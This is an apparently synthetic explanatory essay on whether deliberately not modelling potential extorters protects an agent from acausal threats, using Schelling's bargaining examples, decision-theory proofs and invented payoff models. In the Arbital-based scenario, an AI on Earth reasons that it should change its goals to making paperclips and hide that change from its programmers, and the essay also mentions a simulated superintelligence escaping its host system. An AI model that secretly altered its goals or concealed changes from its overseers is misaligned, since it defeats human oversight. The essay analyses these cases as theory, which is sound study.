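# Declining to Model Potential Extorters: Whether Deliberate Ignorance Protects an Agent from Acausal Threats

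## What is the proposal, and which threats is it meant to stop?

Acausal extortion is a threat that the target learns of only by reasoning about the agent making it. The extorter sends no message and has no physical contact with the target. It might be in a galaxy too far away for any signal to arrive, in the target's future, or in another universe, if there are others. The extorter predicts how the target would respond to a threat, and the target works out for itself that the extorter has made one. The idea belongs to decision theory, the study of how a rational agent should choose. Most of the writing on acausal extortion is in forum posts, many of them on LessWrong, a discussion site where a user called Roko caused an uproar in 2010 with a story about a future AI that punishes people who knew it might exist and did not help to build it.

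One proposed defence is deliberate ignorance, which means choosing not to obtain or work out information one could have. If a target can learn of the threat only by reasoning its way to it, declining to do that reasoning may protect the target.

### A threat without a message

The essay *Factors of extortion scenarios* opens with an example of ordinary extortion. Alice and Bob each have $10,000 and value every dollar equally. Alice has a button that destroys all of Bob's money and costs her $500 to press. She tells Bob that she will press it unless he sends her $1,000. If Bob believes her, he has to choose between losing $1,000 and losing all $10,000.

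Once Bob has refused, pressing the button costs Alice $500 and wins her nothing, so she needs some way to bind herself beforehand, such as a reputation she must keep up or a machine that presses the button for her. If she has one, her decision to threaten Bob depends on her forecast of whether he will pay. The threat is worth making if she thinks he is more than one-third likely to pay, because at one-third her expected gain (a third of $1,000) equals her expected loss (two-thirds of $500).

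An acausal threat can be made without sending a message. Arbital's *Modeling distant superintelligences*, an article from an online reference work on AI safety, outlines a standard case, given here with more detail. A distant paperclip maximizer, an imaginary AI whose only goal is for more paperclips to exist, can use only the matter within its reach, but it would like other regions to produce paperclips too. It reasons that other civilisations will build AIs, that some of these AIs will care about suffering wherever it happens, and that a few of those will think hard about what other minds the universe contains. It predicts how an AI of that kind would respond to a threat. It then rewrites its own code so that it will create vast numbers of suffering minds unless it predicts that the other AI turns to making paperclips.

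Meanwhile, an AI on Earth is thinking about the Fermi paradox, or why humans see no sign of other civilisations among so many stars. It considers which kinds of alien superintelligence are likely and models what one of them, the paperclip maximizer, would do. It concludes that something terrible will happen unless it changes its own goals to making paperclips and hides the change from its programmers. If the AI complies, the extorter gains a planet's worth of paperclips that it will never see. If the AI refuses, and the extorter predicts as well as the story supposes, the extorter has committed itself to using resources on a threat that produces no paperclips.

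Bob could not help hearing Alice's threat, but he could bargain with her or ask to see the button. The AI on Earth can do neither, and its only evidence for the threat is an argument it constructed itself. It has in effect delivered the threat to itself, and the proposed defence tries to remove this step.

The defence is best suited to cases where the two agents will never meet. The forum post *"Fully" acausal trade* distinguishes an agent in the next room from an agent in the next universe. Both make their decisions without contact, but the agent in the next room comes out afterwards and the two interact. An extorter in the next room can then state its terms in person, so a target that has avoided thinking about it has only delayed the threat.

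### Why respond to someone you will never meet?

If the AI on Earth follows causal decision theory, the standard academic account, it could ignore the threat. The theory rates an action only by the effects it causes, and nothing the AI does will physically affect the far galaxy. The theory also gives the extorter no reason to follow through, because a punishment carried out later cannot cause anything better to have happened earlier. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of LessWrong, made this point about Roko's story in a 2014 statement, which the LessWrong moderator Raemon (2023) reprints in *Worrying less about acausal extortion*. An agent that reasons causally is therefore fairly safe unless it comes to suspect that it is running inside the extorter's computer, where the extorter could harm it directly. Arbital lists that as a separate danger.

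Other decision theories do give a distant agent some leverage. The most relevant are updateless theories, which Arbital's *Updateless decision theories* credits to Wei Dai and Vladimir Nesov. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every observation an agent might make ("if a letter comes, burn it; if none comes, carry on"). A prior is the probabilities the agent assigns before observing anything. An updateless agent follows the policy that looks best from its prior and keeps following it after learning more, even when the new knowledge makes the prescribed action look like a clear loss.

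A bet on a coin shows the difference. A reliable predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, she asks the player for $100. If it lands tails, she pays him $1,000, but only if she predicts that he would have paid the $100 on heads. Suppose the coin lands heads. A player who reasons from what he now knows keeps his money, since paying gains him nothing. An updateless player pays because he judges the policy from before the toss, when paying is worth $450 on average (half of $1,000 minus half of $100) and refusing is worth nothing.

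The updateless player gives up $100 for a better outcome in a situation that did not occur, because a prediction of his behavior would have determined that outcome. The paperclip maximizer plays the same role as the predictor. What it does in its own galaxy depends on its prediction of the target's policy, so a target that cares about that galaxy has to treat what happens there as a result of the target's own policy. Two well-disposed agents can use the same link for acausal trade, in which each does what the other wants because it predicts that the other will do the same.

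An updateless agent does not necessarily give in to extorters. Arbital describes such agents as resisting simple forms of blackmail. Because they compare whole policies, they can count in favor of refusing all the threats that nobody bothers to make against a known refuser. Taking predictions of their behavior into account exposes them to threats from distant agents, but it also gives them a reason to refuse.

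### How much does the target have to know?

In this debate, modelling means reasoning about another agent in enough detail to predict what it wants or will do. It can be anything from a passing thought to a full simulation. The risk varies across this range, so it is useful to distinguish four levels.

At the shallowest level of modeling, the target knows only that acausal threats are possible. This gives it no reason to obey any particular extorter, since one might want paperclips and another staples.

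A target models extorters in more depth when it infers a particular demand. To do so, it has to judge which extorters are likely to exist, what they want, and what an agent in its position could give them. The AI in the story reaches this level when it concludes that the demand is for paperclips. It then knows what complying would involve, but not yet whether anyone will punish it for refusing.

Settling that requires checking whether the extorter has really bound itself. Yudkowsky's 2014 statement treats this as a large obstacle, because an extorter would much rather have the target believe the threat than use resources to carry it out. He compares the situation to a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. In that game, each of two players does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each player would most like to defect while the other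 cooperates, expecting cooperation in return. Only very strong knowledge of the other player can rule this out. The target of a threat similarly has to worry that the extorter is bluffing.

A commenter under Raemon's post objected that an extorter might carry out its threats because doing so makes compliance somewhat more likely, even if neither side is certain what the other will do. This objection has some force. If Bob has only this one exchange to consider, he should pay Alice $1,000 to protect $10,000 whenever he thinks she is more than 10 per cent likely to press the button. When the harm is enormous and the demand is small, a target that weighs threats one at a time could give in on fairly weak evidence that the extorter is committed to carrying out the threat.

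The deepest level is simulation, in which the target runs a working copy of the extorter and observes what it does. Raemon guesses that making a specific, conditional deal with an AI this way would take at least a planet-sized brain, and holds that a human who vaguely imagines a future AI is not doing this. Simulation also carries dangers unrelated to threats. Arbital mentions that a simulated hostile superintelligence might break out into the system that runs it, and that simulating a civilisation might wrong sapient beings within it.

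A target may be able to check an extorter's commitment without simulating anyone. Andrew Critch (2023), in *Acausal normalcy*, argues that distant agents would do better to reason about each other through written arguments or formal proofs than through simulation, because these take far less computation and avoid the regress in which A simulates B simulating A. A reviewer of the post agreed that acausal dealings would rely mostly on abstract reasoning, but doubted that proofs are the right model of it, since searching for them is intractable. On either view, banning only simulation would leave much of the danger in place, because the target becomes vulnerable before it simulates anyone, once it has a specific demand in mind and enough confidence that the extorter means it.

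### Three forms of the defence

The strictest form of the proposal is never to model extorters. Yudkowsky proposed it for the first advanced AI systems in the Arbital article, which recommends a design that "just does not think about aliens, period". The article argues that this would sacrifice little, because no known task requires an AI of limited scope to think about distant superintelligences. The rule excludes much more than the threat, since it covers friendly aliens as well as hostile ones.

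A looser form of the proposal allows coarse modelling. The agent may consider what distant agents in general would want or tolerate, but does not work out what any particular one would demand. Critch comes closest to proposing this when he advises people to reason about broadly agreeable norms instead of fixating on a single counterparty who might treat them badly. He thinks one plausible norm is that civilisations with no causal contact should get each other's consent before filling each other's surroundings with copies of themselves. An agent could adopt that norm, and treat extortion as a breach of it, without modelling any particular extorter. However, Critch does not offer his advice as protection against extortion. He believes that no powerful information hazard (true information that does harm by being known) about acausal trade survives careful reasoning, so he sees little need for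 protection.

The remaining form is postponement, in which the agent leaves potential extorters unmodelled until it has fixed its own commitments. Daniel Kokotajlo suggested it as one remedy for a problem he had set out in *The "Commitment Races" problem* (2019), which describes situations where each agent gains by committing itself before it learns what the others have committed to. His simplest case is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and the first to throw out the steering wheel wins, because the other must swerve. "First" here refers to the order in which agents learn about each other, and clock time is only a metaphor for it. An agent that chooses purely by expected consequences will yield to any commitment it has learned of by the time it chooses, unless it has already committed itself to refuse.

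The table shows how much modeling of a potential extorter each form of the proposal allows. The last row is a refusal policy, a fixed disposition not to comply with threats, whatever the target learns about them.

| | Knows such threats are possible | Infers a demand | Checks the commitment | Simulates the extorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never model | At most | No | No | No |
| Model coarsely | Yes | No | No | No |
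| Postpone | Yes | After committing | After committing | After committing |
| Refusal policy | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Ignorance is not refusal

Discussions of acausal threats can easily confuse ignorance with refusal, because the extorter gets nothing in either case. Suppose Alice now sends her demands by letter. Bob could burn the letters unopened, or he could read them all and never pay. If Alice correctly predicts that he will do either, she won't expect to get the $1,000.

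The two Bobs need different skills, though. The Bob who reads his letters must hold firm even though he knows the button is real and everything he owns depends on it. He must also tell threats from offers, since some letters may propose an honest sale. The Bob who burns letters doesn't need that firmness, but he must keep them closed and know which ones to burn before he has read them.

Ignorance is therefore most promising for an agent that cannot rely on itself to refuse. Even an agent that would give in to the first credible threat it understood is safe from threats of this kind, provided that it never comes to understand one and that extorters foresee this. An updateless agent with a sound policy of refusal seems to need this protection much less. Postponement is an intermediate case, because the agent stays ignorant only until it has made a commitment, which may well be a commitment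 to refuse, and can then safely model potential extorters.

Neither defence stops an extorter that committed to its threat regardless of how this particular target would respond. If Alice has already built a machine that presses the button whenever $1,000 fails to arrive, it will ruin Bob if he doesn't pay, whether he read her letter or burned it unread.

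## How can not modelling a threat stop it from being made?

An agent that decides alone never does worse on average by looking at free information, since it can always ignore what it finds. But when an agent is the potential target of a threat, someone else is deciding whether to threaten it, and that decision may depend on what the target will come to know. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, Schelling (1960) argued that an ordinary threat is useless if it never reaches its target, so a person who cannot receive threats may escape them.

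### Threats that never arrive

Schelling was most interested in threats that, like Alice's, the threatener would rather not carry out. The threatener gains only if the target believes him and gives in. If the target never believes him, he has committed himself to a punishment that also hurts him and has gained nothing.

Several of Schelling's examples involve crime. A racketeer cannot sell protection if he never finds his customers at home, and a kidnapper cannot collect a ransom if he cannot reach the family. Schelling also suggested a law, which he admitted was perhaps impractical, that would confine a victim's friends and relatives as soon as a kidnapping occurred, so that the kidnapper would have nobody to bargain with. He thought that cutting off communication could work even when everyone can see why the target has done it.

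Becoming reachable can also create a threat. In Shakespeare's *Measure for Measure*, Angelo plans to execute a prisoner but has no reason to torture him until the prisoner's sister comes to plead for him. Angelo wants her, so he threatens to torture her brother unless she submits. She would have done better to stay away. As Schelling observes, the torture itself is worth nothing to Angelo, and threatening it becomes valuable only once he has somebody to threaten.

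A laboratory game resembles these cases. Two players each claim a share of a sum of money, and both get nothing if their claims add up to more than the sum. If the second player sees the first player's claim before making her own, the first can claim 99 per cent, because she does better to take the remaining 1 per cent than to get nothing. She can protect herself by committing beforehand not to look, provided the first player knows she has done so, because he can then no longer count on her giving way. Poulsen (2025) found that people learn to make this commitment, but only after a substantial time. Deliberate ignorance therefore works in at least one simple bargaining game, but there the first player learns of the commitment directly, which a distant extorter cannot do.

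### When the target's own reasoning is the channel

An acausal threat can reach its target only through the target's own reasoning. In one respect this leaves the target worse off than the people in Schelling's examples. Schelling calculated, hastily by his own account, that an ordinary high-school graduate could destroy a hundred times the value he could produce in a year, and he thought it fortunate that extortionists usually have to identify themselves and communicate openly. An acausal extorter does neither, so nobody can arrest it or block its calls. But a purely acausal threat never reaches a target that does not construct it, and a shopkeeper has no similar control over who comes to his door.

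The target may not have to give up much knowledge to be safe. Schelling describes a witness held in custody, where nobody can tell him what to say. The witness may well guess that someone will hurt him for giving the wrong testimony, but the threat fails because he cannot obey an order he has not received. A target that knows acausal threats are possible, but has not inferred any particular demand, is in the same position.

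A commenter in the LessWrong thread *Is acausal extortion possible* thinks the target could get beyond this point only by simulating both the extorter and the extorter's simulation of the target with a certain accuracy. If that is right, hardly anyone is at risk today. If abstract argument is enough, as Critch supposes, a capable reasoner would have to stop thinking much sooner.

Schelling's discussion of the secret ballot suggests that the ignorance should also be hard to undo. A voter must vote in secret. If secrecy were optional, a gang could order him to show his ballot and punish him for refusing. An agent that can look at threats whenever it chooses is similarly vulnerable, because an extorter might punish it for not looking.

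The comparison has a limit, though. The ballot protects a voter by hiding how he voted, so that no punishment can depend on it. An acausal extorter that predicts well enough knows whether its target would comply, so ignorance has to protect the target by making compliance unlikely.

### A model of the extorter's choice

A simple model with invented numbers illustrates how ignorance and refusal affect the extorter's decision. Setting up a threat, which includes finding a suitable target, predicting it and making a binding commitment, reduces the extorter's payoff by *c*. If the target complies, the extorter gains *g*. If the target does not comply, for whatever reason, the extorter carries out the threat, which reduces its payoff by a further *k*. The target models the threat with probability *m*, meaning that it reasons far enough to know the demand and take it seriously. If it does, it complies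 with probability *y*.

A target that has not modelled the threat cannot comply with it except by accident, so the overall chance of compliance is *m* × *y*. The extorter's expected profit is

*m y g* − (1 − *m y*) *k* − *c*,

which is positive only if

*m y* > (*c* + *k*) / (*g* + *k*).

With *g* = 10, *c* = 1 and *k* = 1, the threshold is 2/11, or about 0.18. Alice's threat to Bob is the special case where *c* = 0 and *m* = 1, and the formula again gives one-third ($500 divided by $1,500).

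The next table applies the model to five targets.

| Target | *m* | *y* | *m* × *y* | Extorter's expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Mostly ignorant | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.05 | −1.45 |
| Informed, mostly refuses | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.10 | −0.90 |
| Slightly more ignorant than the first | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Slightly more ignorant and slightly firmer | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.16 | −0.24 |

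Ignorance lowers *m* and refusal lowers *y*. Because the formula multiplies them, a large enough fall in either removes the profit. A target that complies half the time is safe if it rarely models threats, as is one that models every threat but rarely complies. Smaller reductions in both can also be enough. Lowering *m* from 0.5 to 0.4 leaves the threat profitable, as does lowering *y* by the same amount, but doing both makes it unprofitable.

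In practice the two probabilities may be linked. An agent that relies on ignorance has little reason to practise refusing, so if it works out a demand by mistake, it may be almost certain to comply. If *y* is 1, the agent needs to keep *m* below 0.18 through ignorance alone.

The margin for error shrinks as the prize grows. If *g* is 1,000 instead of 10, the threshold drops to 2/1,001, or about 0.002. The prize might well be this large for a paperclip maximizer hoping for a planet's worth of paperclips. An agent that is sure to comply would then be safe only if the extorter put the chance that the agent models the threat below about 1 in 500. Even a 1 per cent chance that an imperfect refuser will give in also makes the threat worthwhile. An agent is safe against a prize of any size only if *m* or *y* is exactly zero.

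The target benefits if the extorter loses more by carrying out the punishment. If *g* stays at 10 and *k* rises to 10, the threshold becomes 11/20, so the extorter needs a better than even chance of compliance. Bluffing would avoid this loss. If it didn't make the target less likely to comply, it would lower the threshold in the original example from 0.18 to *c*/*g*, or 0.1. But a target that foresees bluffing has less reason to comply, so *y* would probably fall too.

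### What the extorter believes

The extorter decides before it knows what the target will do, so its decision depends on its estimate of *m*. A target that models extorters could therefore avoid threats if every extorter believed it didn't, and ignorance gives a target no protection if extorters believe it models them.

Schelling makes this point about soldiers controlling a riot. Being deaf to threats does the soldiers little good if the rioters think they are listening, because the rioters may then make a threat, fail to get their way and have to carry it out. The soldiers should therefore look impassive, catch nobody's eye and act as if they could not tell one rioter from another.

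An acausal target cannot put on a display of this kind. A forum review of Schelling's book, *Thomas C. Schelling's "Strategy of Conflict"*, describes two parachutists who land apart in the mountains and have to meet. One has a radio that can send but not receive, so he sits on a hill while his partner, who cannot argue with him, climbs for two days to reach him. She later learns that he broke the radio on purpose. The trick works only because he can still transmit. Otherwise, his partner would not have known where he was or that he could not hear her. The target of an acausal threat cannot transmit anything to a distant galaxy, so it has to rely on the extorter to predict its ignorance.

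Some kinds of ignorance should be easier to predict than others. If designers build an AI that cannot think about distant agents, an extorter that can work out the design can also work out the ignorance. A person's private resolution not to think about them would be much harder to predict. Pretending to be ignorant might fool a racketeer, but it would not fool an extorter that accurately predicts the target's reasoning.

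Accurate prediction also lets an extorter choose its victims. Schelling describes motorists in a New York suburb who carried cards showing that they would pay a bribe and keep quiet about it. They showed the cards only after the police had stopped them. If the police could have recognised cardholders on sight, they could have concentrated on arresting them. An extorter that can predict individuals is like a policeman who can see the cards, so it threatens only the agents that would both model the threat and comply.

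An extorter that cannot tell individual agents apart has to decide whom to threaten from their average chance of complying. Suppose it faces 1,000 similar agents, half of which would model its threat, and half of those would comply. The average chance of compliance is 0.25, so it threatens all of them, including the 500 that know nothing about it. If one more agent gives up modelling, the average barely changes and that agent gains nothing. At least 137 would have to give it up before the threat stopped being worthwhile. Deliberate ignorance here protects the group more than the individual, and every agent that works out extorters' demands makes it slightly more worthwhile to threaten the others.

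Misjudgement harms both sides. Suppose the extorter estimates *m* at 0.5 when it is actually 0.01, and *y* is 0.5. The extorter expects a profit of 0.75 but loses almost 2 on average. The target has a 99.5 per cent chance of being punished, nearly always for disobeying a demand it never knew about. Schelling thought genuine ignorance may be the most convincing defence, but he warned that both sides lose if it fails to convince the threatener and he commits himself.

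### When extorters punish ignorance

Some people who enforce rules go easy on those who miss the instructions. Schelling describes a motorist at a busy junction who avoids looking at the policeman directing traffic and takes a right of way he does not deserve. If the motorist had plainly seen the signal and ignored it, the policeman would have had to give him a ticket. Instead, the policeman may think him merely stupid and let him go.

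Courts can be stricter. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc., et al. v. SEB S. A* (2011), a Hong Kong manufacturer had copied a French company's deep fryer and asked a lawyer to check for patents without telling him about the copying. The Court could see no motive for withholding this except to deny knowledge later. It applied the doctrine of wilful blindness, which treats a person as knowing a fact if he believes it is very probably true and takes deliberate steps to avoid confirming it. *A Summary of the Supreme Court's Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S.A* (Arner, 2011) explains that the Court rejected a lower court's looser standard of deliberate indifference to a known risk. Someone who never suspected anything can therefore still plead ignorance.

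An extorter could adopt the same rule and punish any agent that suspected a threat and chose not to look further. An agent that uses deliberate ignorance as a defence fits this description well, since it must suspect there is something to avoid. An AI that is ignorant only because its designers made it so might not fit, because it was the designers who suspected a threat.

Some experimental evidence suggests that ignorance is less useful when it is chosen. Conrads and Irlenbusch (2013), in *Strategic ignorance in ultimatum bargaining*, tested Schelling's idea that a bargainer can gain from knowing less. An earlier account of the experiment, *Strategic ignorance in bargaining*, describes a game in which a proposer makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer of one of two options. One option always pays the proposer more. Chance determines whether that option also suits the responder, who always knows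 whether it does. Proposers from whom the experimenters withheld this information almost always got the option they preferred. Proposers who chose not to know benefited when responders were uncertain about the proposer's intentions.

This result is in some tension with Schelling's claim that a target can openly cut off communication and still deter a threat. The two may differ because the responders could resent a proposer for avoiding the facts, whereas a calculating extorter would care only about its chance of success. The game also involved offers instead of threats, so it is weak evidence about extortion.

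A calculating extorter would punish ignorance only if it gained by doing so. The extorter in the model punishes every failure to comply, so it spends *k* even on targets that never knew of the threat. If it could tell ignorance from refusal, sparing the ignorant would raise its expected profit from 0.75 to 1.25 when *m* and *y* are both 0.5. Punishing the ignorant is worthwhile only if it makes targets more likely to look, and in this case it would have to raise *m* from 0.5 to more than 0.59. Against a target with *m* at 0.1, it would have to raise *m* above 0.36 to make any profit at all.

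It is hard to see how an acausal extorter could deter deliberate ignorance by punishing it. A company can learn from published court rulings that deliberate ignorance is no excuse. But a target would have to model extorters to learn that a distant one punishes ignorance, so an agent that never models them has no reason to change its behaviour. The extorter could still hurt such an agent, but it would gain nothing by doing so.

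An agent that allows itself coarse modelling is more exposed. Without considering any particular extorter, it might conclude that some extorters punish agents that decline to model them. It would then already understand the demand "Look at what I want, or suffer", and could remain ignorant only by refusing it. An agent that chose ignorance because it could not trust itself to refuse threats would still have to refuse this one.

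### Threats that ignorance cannot prevent

Being unreachable helps only before the threatener has committed to the threat. Schelling writes that it does no good to be "out of town, when the messenger arrives with the committed threat". Ignorance can prevent an acausal threat only if the extorter's decision to commit depended on a prediction of the target. In that case, the target's ignorance could have prevented the threat even if the extorter made its decision a billion years ago.

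An extorter might disregard such predictions because it enjoys punishing. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Unpacking the Concept of "Blackmail"* imagines someone who likes blowing up cars and demands $10,000 to leave a particular car alone. Because he enjoys carrying out the threat, *k* is negative. If *k* is −2 and *c* is 1, he gains a net 1 even from a target that is certain not to comply.

The post defines blackmail as leaving the victim with two options that are both worse than the default, meaning what would have happened if the blackmailer had decided not to blackmail. For the owner of the car, the default may be that the car explodes. Paying $10,000 to save a more expensive car would then leave him better off than if the bomber had never thought of asking, and not knowing about the demand would only deprive him of the chance to pay.

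Another example with invented numbers shows how extorters who make threats whatever the target does affect the case for ignorance. Suppose a target meets such an extorter with probability 0.01 and suffers 100 units of harm if it does not comply. An ignorant target loses 1 unit on average, and so does an informed target that understands the threat and refuses. A target known to comply loses only 20 units per threat, but it also attracts extorters who would not have threatened the other two. If it faces a threat with probability 0.2, it loses 4 units on average.

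One commenter under the blackmail post argues that a person who pays gives blackmailers a reason to spend more effort looking for damaging information about him. Another argues that a person is less likely to be threatened if he has convincingly committed himself not to pay.

On these figures, an agent that would otherwise comply loses 3 less by staying ignorant, while an agent that can refuse gains nothing. Complying would be better than either ignorance or refusal if the complier's chance of being threatened were below 0.05, because it would then lose less than 1. The ignorant target would lose more than the complier's 4 if its combined chance of being threatened rose above 0.04, either because more extorters threatened everyone or because more of them misjudged whom they were dealing with. Nobody knows the real probabilities, and the figures leave out any offers of trade that an ignorant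 agent would miss.

An informed agent that pays only the extorters who threaten everyone gives other extorters a reason to do the same. If they did not respond to this policy, the agent would lose 0.2 on average (a 0.01 chance of paying 20), which is less than in any of the cases above and a fifth of what the ignorant agent loses. An ignorant agent cannot follow the policy because it does not know what anyone is demanding. But other extorters can foresee the exception. An extorter that would have left a refuser alone now gains by binding itself to threaten regardless of what the target does, since the agent will then pay it too. If enough extorters do this to bring the chance of a threat back up to 0.2, the agent loses 4 on average again, and it would have done better to commit to refusing before they bound themselves.

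## Does deliberate ignorance protect an agent that fixes its policy in advance?

An updateless agent judges whole policies from its prior, so it can decide how to treat a threat before it knows whether anyone has made one. If it can trust itself to follow through, it has little reason to avoid learning about threats. A short proof confirms this for an ideal agent. Most of the disagreement concerns real agents, whose priors may be wrong or leave out extorters.

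### Ignorance shortens the list of policies

Macé, Clifton and Kollin (2023), in *Open-minded updatelessness*, express the updateless rule as a formula. The agent chooses the policy σ with the highest value of

*U*(σ) = Σₒ *p*(σ → *o*) *u*(*o*).

Here *o* is a possible outcome, *u*(*o*) is how much the agent values it, and *p*(σ → *o*) is the probability of that outcome if the agent follows σ. The agent takes these probabilities from its prior. They depend on the whole policy, so they can account for other agents who predict the policy and react to it.

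Decision theories differ on what "supposing" means. Evidential decision theory uses the ordinary conditional probability of the outcome given the policy. Functional decision theory, a close relative of the updateless theories, uses the probability the outcome would have if the agent's decision procedure produced that policy. The argument about ignorance holds on either reading.

Suppose an agent can observe that it has worked out a threat and knows the demand. Its policy can then prescribe one action if it observes this and another if it doesn't. An agent that never models threats never observes this, so ignorance limits it to policies that prescribe the same action whether or not there was a threat to find.

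Call the full set of policies *F* and the limited set *I*. Every policy in *I* is also in *F*, so

max *U*(σ) over *I* ≤ max *U*(σ) over *F*.

An agent that fixes its policy in advance cannot do better by staying ignorant of a threat than by choosing the best policy available to it when informed. An informed agent can always copy an ignorant one by doing what it would have done if it had never considered the threat, which in practice means refusing. If extorters would have left the ignorant agent alone because they foresaw no compliance, they will leave an informed agent that copies it alone for the same reason.

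The example of Alice's letters to Bob shows when the extra policies are useful. Suppose Bob assigns probability *q* to Alice having already built a machine that destroys his $10,000 unless he pays her $1,000. If she hasn't built one, she threatens him only if she correctly predicts that he will pay. If Bob's policy is to read his letters and pay, he loses $1,000 either way. If his policy is to read them and refuse, or to burn them unread, he loses $10,000 if there is a machine and nothing if there isn't.

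| Value of *q* | Burns letters | Reads and refuses | Reads and pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | loses $100 | loses $100 | loses $1,000 |
| 0.10 | loses $1,000 | loses $1,000 | loses $1,000 |
| 0.20 | loses $2,000 | loses $2,000 | loses $1,000 |

Whatever *q* is, the better of the two reading policies does at least as well as burning. When *q* is above 0.1, reading is strictly better because it lets Bob pay. These figures hold *q* fixed, but extorters may have reason to build more machines if Bob is known to pay. A prior that allowed for this would make paying look worse, but burning would still do no better than refusing.

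The proof applies only to an agent that does what its policy prescribes. If Bob resolves to refuse but then pays in a panic, he was never following a policy of refusal, and an accurate predictor would have foreseen the payment.

### Why free information can hurt other agents

The statistician I. J. Good published a similar result in 1967 for an agent deciding alone. He proved that a coherent agent always prefers collecting free evidence to ignoring it. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, finds forerunners of the argument in an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

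A walker thinks there is a 40 per cent chance of rain. Carrying an umbrella gives him a utility of −2. Leaving it at home gives him −10 if it rains and 0 if it stays dry, or −4 on average. If he must decide now, he takes the umbrella. If he can first see a perfect forecast without losing any utility, he takes the umbrella only when rain is coming, and his average improves from −2 to −0.8.

The general proof compares two quantities. Let *E*ₖ be the possible answers to some question, *A*ⱼ the available acts, and *V*(*A*ⱼ | *E*ₖ) the value of an act when that answer is true. Deciding now is worth

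maxⱼ Σₖ *p*(*E*ₖ) *V*(*A*ⱼ | *E*ₖ),

because the agent has to choose one act for every answer. Learning first is worth

Σₖ *p*(*E*ₖ) maxⱼ *V*(*A*ⱼ | *E*ₖ),

because it can choose the best act for each answer separately. The second figure is never lower, and it is higher if some answer would change the agent's mind.

Both lines use the same probabilities *p*(*E*ₖ), which is reasonable for the weather, since rain doesn't depend on what the walker would do about a forecast. But whether Alice threatens Bob depends on what he would do about a letter. Suppose there is no machine and Bob picks the best action after reading his post. Faced with a real threat, he pays $1,000 to save $10,000. Alice foresees this and writes to him. If he had burned his letters unread, she would not have written, so free information has made him $1,000 poorer. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, which sets out the proof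 in similar terms, calls its conclusion "clearly false" and looks for the problem in the proof's assumptions.

The updateless version of the argument still holds because it compares policies, and the probability of being threatened depends on the policy. An agent that instead picks the best action after every observation can end up with a bad policy overall, and may well want to limit what it observes.

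The harm can also be blamed on what Alice knows instead of what Bob knows. In *The Positive Value of Information*, Neyman (1991) objected to the usual way of showing that information can hurt a player, which compares the equilibria of two separate games. (In an equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone.) He placed both situations inside one larger game and found that a player cannot be worse off in equilibrium if only that player's information improves. If Bob secretly steams open a letter while Alice still believes he burns them all, he loses nothing. But a target cannot look in secret when the extorter predicts it accurately.

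Commenters under Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024) discuss "sophisticated choice", the standard philosophical theory of decisions spread over time, in which an agent foresees what it will choose later and makes its first choice accordingly. A sophisticated Bob knows that he would pay if he opened the letter, so he burns it. One commenter observes that such an agent would still rewrite itself if it could, for example by turning itself into an agent that pays before the coin toss in the $100 bet. By the same reasoning, a sophisticated Bob would rather become someone who refuses threats, and he burns his letters only because he can't.

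### When looking is harmful in itself

Replying to Soto, Yudkowsky writes that a rational agent "should never need to remain ignorant of anything". He sees updatelessness as a way of thinking that keeps information from harming the agent. The one exception he allows is when another agent punishes it specifically for having learned something. He regards such a punisher as perverse and expects it to lose some of its own value by punishing.

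In this case the outcome depends on both the agent's policy for dealing with threats and whether the agent looked. An informed agent that acts exactly like an ignorant one can still do worse because it is informed, so the step about copying fails.

This can happen even if the other agent isn't perverse. Suppose an extorter can tell which targets model threats, but not how a given target would respond. It knows that half of the targets that model threats give in. With the figures from the last section, it expects a profit of 3.5 from threatening any target that models threats, and a loss from threatening one that models them only a tenth of the time. It can't distinguish a target that models threats and always refuses from the others that model them, so it threatens that target and then punishes it. The extorter loses by threatening this target but gains on average. Even an agent that always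 refuses would therefore do better here by staying ignorant.

Such an extorter would, oddly, know what a target thinks about but not what the target concludes. This is most plausible when the target's design fixes what it can think about, but its choices come from long and complicated reasoning.

Modelling extorters can also harm the agent directly. A simulated superintelligence might escape regardless of the agent's policy on threats, and working out what extorters want uses time and computing power. Good's theorem doesn't cover these cases because it applies only to free information. An agent that is still choosing its policy may also come across a threat before it has decided to refuse.

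An updateless agent can deal with all these cases by including in its policy the decision whether to model a potential extorter. It then compares policies that include modelling with policies that don't, and stays ignorant wherever that is better according to its prior. Ignorance may protect such an agent, but the agent doesn't need a separate rule requiring ignorance.

### What if the prior is wrong?

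Soto agrees that an updateless agent need not fear information. It decides from its prior whether to let a later action depend on a given fact. That dependence helps the agent respond well to its situation, but other agents may exploit it. Soto argues that no rule settles this trade-off for every set of beliefs. Agents with different priors will settle it differently and may commit to conflicting policies.

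Another commenter called updatelessness the general solution to information hazards, and blamed commitment races on faulty reasoning that treats accurate knowledge of others as dangerous. Earlier in the exchange, Soto had pointed out to this commenter that an updateless agent does whatever looks best from its prior. He argued that any real prior will leave out a great deal because the world is so complex. Soto accepts that it helps if the agent's prior includes the possibility that something is missing, but he thinks the prior has to end somewhere, long before the agent knows enough to bind itself forever.

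Soto takes Yudkowsky to expect that superintelligences will coordinate well enough to avoid these races. Soto replies that a machine that improves at Go can beat humans more easily, but not a copy of itself, because the copy improves too. He thinks reaching good agreements is more like playing the copy, since smarter agents also find cleverer ways to take a larger share. He grants that the ability to cooperate might grow faster than the ability to cheat, but regards this as an extra assumption.

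If Soto is right about priors, ignorance could help an updateless agent. Suppose Bob believes that *q* is 0.2 when it is really 0.01. By his own prior, the best policy is to read his letters and pay, so he loses $1,000. If he burned them, he would lose only $100 on average. This is consistent with the proof, which measures value by Bob's own prior. By that prior, he would lose $2,000 on average by burning the letters, so he sees no reason to do it, although a friend who knew the true value of *q* might burn them for him.

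If Bob makes the opposite mistake and thinks *q* is 0.01 when it is really 0.2, he refuses and loses $2,000 on average. He would lose just as much by burning the letters. Ignorance therefore helps only when the prior makes the agent too willing to comply. Correcting the prior would be better, since an informed Bob could also respond to offers and warnings. Designers who could not correct an AI's prior would have some reason to restrict what it can model.

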